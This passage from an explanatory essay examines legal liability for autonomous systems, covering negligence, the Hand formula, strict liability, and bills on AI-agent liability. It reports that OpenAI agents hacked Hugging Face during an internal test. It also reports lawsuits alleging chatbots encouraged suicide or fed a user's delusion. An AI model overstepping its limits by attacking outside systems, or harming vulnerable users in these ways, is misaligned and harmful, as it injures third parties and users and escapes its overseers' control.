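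The main drawback is the loss of privacy. The model company has to keep its customers' conversations for a time, linked to their accounts, so that it can search them. The search for meaning is more intrusive than the search for a code, because software has to compare the content of many innocent people's sessions with the signal. Chocron and colleagues propose accepting requests only from authenticated bodies with a legitimate reason, limiting how many those bodies can make, and keeping a record for auditors. These rules matter because a government could put the same signal on a web page about a protest and ask which accounts' agents had read it.

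Agents could instead identify themselves. Chan and colleagues discuss identifiers that show a website that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. A police tip form could then reject agents automatically, without searching anyone's logs. But criminals could be expected to leave the identifier off, and honest users would reveal some information at every site their agent visited. A general label that means only "this is an AI agent" would reveal much less and would have been enough in Philadelphia. Chan and colleagues do not call for adopting any of these measures immediately, partly because they could harm privacy and give power to a few companies.

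### Signs that the loop is broken

The delivery company can compare its records with its forecasts. It expected children to climb on the robots about 36 times a year, and the signal to drop during about 15 crossings. If the first year's log contains two climbing incidents and no lost signals, the most likely explanation is that the robots or the staff are failing to record incidents.

The company should record who discovered each incident and how many days after it happened. If customers or journalists discovered most of them, the monitoring needs work, even if the staff respond well once they know.

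Other signs are in the paperwork. Staff may close one alarm after another as "expected behaviour" without recording what they checked. The hazard list may not have been updated since launch, although the robots have since slid on leaves, encountered a street market and carried a parcel of drugs. The near-miss reports may all come from one depot, probably because its manager thanks people for reporting.

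A drill can reveal problems that don't appear in a company's records. Someone from head office could lay a robot on its side across a quiet pavement, stand beside it to keep people safe, and phone the number on the lid to report that it nearly hit a child. The company can time how long the report takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the fleet.

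## How courts and lawmakers judge whether designers took enough care

Suppose one of the delivery company's robots knocks over a woman at a bus stop and breaks her hip. To make the company pay for her treatment, she has to show under some legal rules that its designers were careless, and under others only that the robot was defective. Either way, the court will examine decisions that engineers made months or years before the accident.

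### What the injured person has to prove

The most widely available claim in the United States is negligence, which is legal fault for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. The teacher would have to prove five things:

- Duty: the company owed her reasonable care.
- Breach: it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
- Factual cause: with proper care, the robot would not have hurt her.
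- Proximate cause: her injury was closely connected to the carelessness and not a freak result of it.
- Injury: she suffered a kind of harm for which courts award compensation.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that foreseeability matters to duty, breach and proximate cause. A judge decides whether there was a duty, and a jury usually decides the rest. Jurors are supposed to judge the danger as it looked beforehand. In an example Abungu repeats, two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

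The teacher never bought anything from the company, which would once have been a serious obstacle to suing it. But in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to anyone its product may foreseeably injure.

Twelve years later, judges on the same court disagreed about where to draw the limit. A railway guard had knocked a passenger's package to the ground, the fireworks inside exploded, and Helen Palsgraf was hurt some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the majority that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone standing where she was. Judge William Andrews thought that everyone owes care to everyone else, and that a jury should decide whether an injury is too remote. The disagreement still matters to designers because a judge who follows Cardozo can dismiss a case before a jury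 hears any evidence about how the designers worked.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless, and in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) he wrote his reasoning as algebra. Omitting a precaution is careless if:

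B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution would prevent only part of the expected loss (P × L), B should be compared with only that part.

Suppose the robot fleet causes 3.65 serious injuries a year, or one per million trips, and each costs $500,000. Fitting padded bumpers would cost $200,000 a year and prevent a fifth of the injuries.

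total harm = 3.65 × $500,000 = $1,825,000

harm prevented = 0.2 × $1,825,000 = $365,000

Leaving off the bumpers is careless because they cost less than the harm they prevent. The company could not excuse the omission by showing that its robots very nearly meet its own safety target, since even a robot that met the target comfortably could lack a cheap precaution that a reasonable company would have taken.

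The calculation has to consider each extra precaution separately. Suppose a thicker bumper would cost $350,000 a year and prevent a quarter of the injuries, or $456,250 of harm. It would cost $150,000 more than the ordinary bumper but prevent only $91,250 more harm. Under the formula, the company needs to fit only the ordinary bumper, even though the thicker one would prevent more harm than it costs.

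### What the formula leaves out

The answer depends heavily on valuing each injury at $500,000. At $250,000 an injury, the ordinary bumpers would save only $182,500, and leaving them off would no longer be careless. Estimates based on lost earnings also put a lower value on a retired teacher's hip injury than on a banker's, even though both are equally painful.

The formula also counts a dollar the same whoever loses it. If the company skips the bumpers, it keeps the $200,000 and pedestrians suffer the injuries. The legal scholar Gregory Keating, whose work Abungu draws on, argues that physical injury deserves special weight because it damages a person's ability to lead their life. He would require designers to prevent such injuries as far as they reasonably can, even when the last precautions cost more than they save. This seems right for deaths and permanent disabilities among people who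 never agreed to the risk, though few people would apply it to every bruise.

Nobody knows P, the probability of harm, for a new machine. If a court accepted a figure like the Therac-25 analysts' one in 100 billion, it would excuse almost any failure to take precautions. The probability of deliberate misuse also changes as people learn about weaknesses, such as when a thief reads about a weak lock.

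Judges usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done, without giving them a formula. Companies have good reason to be wary of presenting cost-benefit calculations. In 1973 Ford sent regulators an analysis of a proposed rule on fuel leaks. It compared a cost of $11 per vehicle with a benefit of $200,000 per life saved, and concluded that the rule was too expensive. The $200,000 figure came from the regulator, but the analysis became a lasting example of corporate callousness.

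### Defective products and strict liability

Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to some defective products.

If one robot leaves the factory with a loose brake bolt, it has a manufacturing defect because it differs from its own design. The manufacturer has to pay for the resulting injury, however good its inspections were. If every robot has a sharp metal corner, the claim is for a design defect. Many courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which uses much of Hand's reasoning. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A manufacturer can also be liable for inadequate warnings. *Benavides v. Tesla* involved both design and warnings.

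The choice between negligence and strict liability affects the bumper decision less than one might think. The table compares negligence with strict liability, which makes the company pay for every injury its robots cause. The comparison assumes that every injured person sues, that courts make no mistakes, and that experts can tell which injuries a bumper would have prevented.

| Rule | Yearly cost without bumpers | Yearly cost with bumpers |
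|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $365,000 in damages | $200,000 for bumpers |
| Strict liability | $1,825,000 in damages | $200,000 for bumpers and $1,460,000 in damages |

Under both negligence and strict liability, the company saves $165,000 by fitting the bumpers. The injuries that still happen cost $1.46 million, which the victims bear under negligence and the company bears under strict liability. Strict liability therefore forces the company to raise its prices or run fewer robots if deliveries don't earn enough to cover that cost.

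A robot is a product, but an AI agent that people use through a website may not be. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. He thinks ordinary negligence is the only kind of claim that clearly applies to AI developers now.

### When a maker answers for someone else's crime

In 1770 a man named Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded English market. It landed beside one trader, who threw it away to protect himself. Another did the same, and it exploded in the face of a man named Scott, who lost an eye. The court held Shepherd liable, even though two other people had thrown the firework after him.

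Lawyers call what the two traders did an intervening cause. If a later act is so independent or unexpected that the first person should no longer be held responsible for the harm, it becomes a superseding cause. A deliberate crime often counts as one, but not when the risk of that crime was the reason for taking care. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a Washington landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. Crime in the building had been rising while the landlord reduced its security. The landlord could hardly call the attack a superseding cause, since the security it had cut was meant to prevent such attacks.

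On this reasoning, a company that protects 1,000 robots with the same password could be liable if an intruder drives one into a cyclist. The company would have a much better defence if someone dropped a robot from a bridge.

Judges can also protect ordinary businesses by ruling that they have no duty. Courts have not required car dealers to check whether customers have driving licences, according to the American Law Institute's summary of the law, which Ramakrishnan cites. Dealers can foresee that some buyers will drive badly, but judges have been reluctant to send every such case to a jury. A developer of general-purpose software could ask for the same treatment, but its request would be less convincing if it had ignored reports that a particular customer was running scams.

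Three US Supreme Court rulings make it harder to treat a supplier as a criminal's accomplice:

- In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an attack by Islamic State by hosting and recommending the group's posts.
- In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers who sold to traffickers.
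- In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (2026), it held that an internet provider was not liable for customers' copyright infringement merely because it kept serving people it knew were infringing.

These cases somewhat favor a developer that sells a general model to everyone, knowing that a few customers will commit fraud, but not one that builds a model especially for fraudsters. However, none of the rulings decided what ordinary negligence law requires, and a supplier can be negligent without wanting the crime to happen. A federal statute also blocks most lawsuits against gun makers over criminals' use of their guns, and AI developers have no equivalent protection.

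### Harm that nobody predicted in detail

Developers of AI agents may also argue in their defence that nobody could have known what the agent would do. Abungu imagines a hospital where an agent that schedules operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the mistake arose from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent and the hospital's data.

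The result could depend on the state. Courts in Oregon effectively presume that the developer owed a duty. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska start from the same presumption but allow policy reasons to override it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, so the patient's family might lose early in the case because it couldn't show that anyone should have expected this particular scheduling error.

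Abungu proposes that courts treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care. The plaintiff could then argue breach and proximate cause, and the developer could still win by showing that it had been careful. Abungu reasons that an agent's opacity results partly from its developer's choices, so a company that prefers performance to transparency should not benefit in court from being unable to explain its product.

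The scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the question of duty. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm won't make people more careful, because nobody can take precautions against what they can't anticipate. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that developers might respond by building more transparent systems.

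The first part of his answer is stronger, because a developer can easily foresee that a hospital scheduler might put patients in the wrong order. The second part is doubtful, because nobody yet knows how to build a fully transparent language model with comparable abilities. The developer's only choice may be whether to sell the agent to hospitals at all. Under the proposal, the developer could still repeat its argument about an unexpected chain of events when the jury considers proximate cause, but by then the family will probably have seen the company's test records.

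### Whether developers should pay without fault

Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury. Ramakrishnan points out that a customer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent will often recover nothing under negligence law, even if the developer was careless. Courts recognise a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, and the same can be true of severe emotional distress. He calls this the "remedial black-hole problem".

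He proposes borrowing from the law on deliberate wrongs. Developers would have a duty to take reasonable care not to release an agent that commits what would be a crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. For example, a person who tricks a customer out of money commits fraud, so a developer would owe the customer reasonable care to keep its agent from doing the same.

Ramakrishnan also wants to make negligence easier to prove by letting a jury infer it from a model's clearly flawed behavior alone. Courts have long allowed similar inferences. In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, and the court did not require him to identify who had dropped it.

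He stops short of a general rule of strict liability for misuse, which would make developers pay even when they had not been careless. Under such a rule, if a model taught programming so well that a beginner became skilled enough to steal from someone's digital wallet, the developer would have to pay for the theft. It would then have a strong incentive to teach everyone less. The thousands of honest students who benefit don't pay the developer the full value of what they learn, so that value would not offset the damages.

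The argument for strict liability is an old one. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English court made the owner of a steam traction engine pay after its sparks set fire to a haystack. The court reasoned that if the owner's profits couldn't cover the damage, the engine should not be running. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil favours strict liability for advanced AI, with subsidies to reward benefits that developers can't charge for. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because even a generously subsidised developer would save money by making its model refuse any request that might lead to a claim. To prevent this, a subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which no government is likely to manage.

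His reply works well for a programming tutor but less well for the delivery robot, because the robot mainly benefits shops and customers who pay for deliveries. If those payments can't cover the cost of a few broken hips a year, the company is making pedestrians subsidise the deliveries.

Some scholars would confine strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new viruses. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally applied the existing version of this rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The boundary would also be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power station by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but a model that finds flaws in complicated code could be used for attack or defence. This is a fair objection to a broad rule, but lawmakers could still write a short list of abilities that have almost no innocent use for the general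 public.

### Treating an agent as a product

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks much of this debate exaggerates how unusual AI is. He argues that agents largely resemble traditional products and that courts need to refine the existing rules rather than replace them. For example, it may be uncertain whether an agent caused an injury, but courts already deal with similar uncertainty when they decide whether a doctor's mistake made a sick patient worse.

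His boldest suggestion is to classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Suppose the delivery company trained its robots on street pictures with hardly any wheelchairs, and a robot hits a wheelchair user. If the inadequate data counts as a manufacturing defect, the victim doesn't have to identify a better design or show that the engineers were careless.

A manufacturing defect, however, is normally a flaw in one item, such as the loose bolt, while the missing pictures of wheelchairs affect every robot in the fleet. Ramakrishnan makes this point about malfunctioning models, which he thinks fit better under design defects. It is also unclear how many pictures would be enough. A court would probably have to ask what a reasonable developer would have collected, which is the kind of negligence test the rule was meant to avoid. Treating missing data as a manufacturing defect works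 best when the company failed to meet its own written standard for the data, because the product then differs from its design.

Product liability law is also hard to apply when nobody has sold anything. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and one of the models they used had never been released. Ramakrishnan lists internal use, stolen models and many open-source releases as situations that product liability may not cover. Negligence law can cover them, but a victim whose losses are only financial may still have trouble recovering damages.

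### Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

American courts have started to face these questions in lawsuits about chatbots. The table lists the families' allegations, which no court has established as facts.

| Case | Allegation | Filed |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot drew Sewell Setzer, aged 14, into an emotional and sexualised relationship that contributed to his suicide | October 2024 |
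| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT encouraged Adam Raine, aged 16, to take his own life and discouraged him from confiding in his family | August 2025 |
| Seven cases against OpenAI | ChatGPT contributed to four deaths and to three other users' psychological crises | November 2025 |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and he killed her | December 2025 |

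In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the *Garcia* case. Character Technologies had argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but she would not accept this so early in the case. She also allowed product liability claims to continue where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no jury will decide whether the app was defective, a question Conway's ruling left open. Other courts don't have to follow her ruling.

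Of these cases, Ramakrishnan's list of early suits cites a judge's decision only for *Garcia*, and it cites the OpenAI cases by their complaints. Raine's family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch its GPT-4o model a day before a Google announcement, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. If the family can prove this, it will be strong evidence of carelessness.

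OpenAI denies causing Raine's death. In its reply to the lawsuit, it partly blamed his misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A defence of misuse is much weaker if the company should have expected the behaviour. Distressed teenagers confide in whoever seems to listen, and a service with hundreds of millions of users will certainly have some among them. The repeated advice to seek help supports OpenAI's defence, but it also suggests that the system detected the danger many times and kept the conversation going.

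Causation may be harder for the families to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions, and OpenAI can point to other troubles in a user's life. In the *First County Bank* case, the company can argue that the son's decision to kill was his own. His mother never used the chatbot, so nobody can say she accepted its risks. The court will have to decide whether violence against someone close to a delusional user is the kind of harm that made the alleged design careless. It seems reasonable to conclude that it is if the chatbot did tell the son that his mother was an enemy.

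The content of the conversation should matter too. Ramakrishnan compares two cases. In the first, a model encourages a user to die. In the second, a model answers factual questions from a lawyer who says he is researching AI liability and later takes his own life. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness in the first case, but thinks strict liability in the second would make developers withhold useful information from everyone.

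### New laws and bills

Lawmakers have proposed several ways to make claims easier.

| Measure | Main change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makes companies strictly liable for defective software and AI | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| California's AB 316 | Stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy | In force since January 2026 |
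| AI LEAD Act | Classifies AI systems as products and creates a federal right to sue | Bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Makes developers and operators liable for hacking by agents | Senate bill announced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Makes it easier for third parties to sue AI developers | House draft published in October 2026 |

The European directive makes the biggest difference to someone like the injured teacher. She would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect hurt her, but not that anyone was careless. A court could order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refused. The court could also presume a defect if one was likely but technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. Poor protection against hackers can itself make a product defective, and a criminal's role in exploiting the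 weakness doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim.

The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or free open-source software supplied outside a business. Companies can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer might try to use it when an agent behaves in a strange new way, but it would probably fail if researchers had already published warnings about that kind of behaviour.

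California's law is much narrower. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The law therefore rules out the crudest version of the responsibility-gap argument but leaves open the question of foreseeability, which Abungu wants to settle.

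The AI LEAD Act would extend product liability to AI throughout the United States. Senator Josh Hawley, one of its sponsors, said that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and should be able to sue an AI company too, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to the committee's summary. The bill's text, in the committee's *AI LEAD Act*, has a section on "unconscionable" limits on liability, which could help with the licence terms that Helen Nissenbaum criticised. States could keep their own stronger protections, according to the law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

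The most questionable part of the bill is its timing. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. That would help families who have already lost someone, but courts could also end up judging designers by a rule that didn't exist when they made their decisions and so couldn't have made them more careful.

### Hacking without a human hacker

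Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 in response to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The day before, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing why the existing crime of hacking may not fit such incidents. Prosecutors often have to prove intent, a requirement lawmakers wrote with human offenders in mind (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to break into another company. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also found that existing law may not make clear who is liable.

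葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a US senator's bill on liability for AI agents. Operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face both if they knew or should have known that the agent was able to hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

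OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face attack. It knew that its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they hacked. A case under such a law would therefore depend on whether its precautions were reasonable, and prosecutors would presumably ask why staff let the test continue after the alarm on 27 June.

"Should have known" is a normal standard for making a company pay damages, but a severe one for imprisoning someone, which Murphy has said could happen to executives. Under it, an engineer could become a criminal through an honest misjudgement about what a model can do. It would be fairer to keep this standard for civil claims and reserve criminal penalties for people who knew about the danger and ignored it.

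According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act focuses on third parties. This focus is justified because a bystander has no contract with the developer and cannot choose a safer product. The mother in the *First County Bank* case and Hugging Face were both in that position.

### Relying on lawsuits instead of new rules

President Trump and many Republicans in Congress want to hold back on regulation so that American companies can compete with China. At the White House in September 2026, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". If Congress adds nothing stronger, people who are harmed will depend mainly on the courts.

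One reasonable argument for this approach is that regulators have to guess which dangers will matter, while a court can examine an injury that has already happened. A company that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to look for precautions no official has thought of. Ohm told the senators that judge-made law has adapted to new situations for centuries, but he still encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

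Weil warns of an "accountability gap" in current law. If an agent causes harm even though its developer and user both took reasonable care, nobody has to pay under negligence law. He proposes strict liability, with punitive damages for some conduct. This would compensate more victims, but only up to what a company or its insurer can afford.

The limit on what a company can pay also weakens its incentive to be careful. Suppose a company worth $1 billion could cause a disaster costing $10 billion, and a precaution costing $1.5 million would cut the chance of it from 0.2% to 0.08%. The precaution prevents $12 million of expected harm, so the company ought to take it. But the company cannot lose more than $1 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces its expected payments from $2 million to $800,000. That saves $1.2 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so a company that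 cared only about money would not take it.

Negligence can work better than strict liability here. If the company takes the precaution and a court accepts this as reasonable care, the company owes nothing after a disaster. It therefore saves the whole $2 million, more than the precaution costs. Ramakrishnan gives this weakness of strict liability as another reason to prefer negligence. The advantage disappears if the court can't identify the precaution the company should have taken, which is quite likely with a new technology. For a large enough disaster, neither rule would be sufficient.

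Lawsuits can also discourage companies from studying the safety of their products. If the delivery company's engineers calculate that bumpers would prevent a fifth of the injuries, and managers decide not to fit them, the teacher's lawyer will show that calculation to the jury. A company that never made the calculation has less evidence to hand over. Courts can partly correct this by treating a failure to analyse obvious dangers as careless in itself, but they may never learn about a danger that nobody outside the company has noticed.

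Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for advanced AI, because society relies heavily on developers to discover its risks. Although he defends negligence law, he concludes that it can't govern the technology on its own. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are investigating the dangers properly. The reporting laws now coming into force mostly provide information after something has gone wrong.
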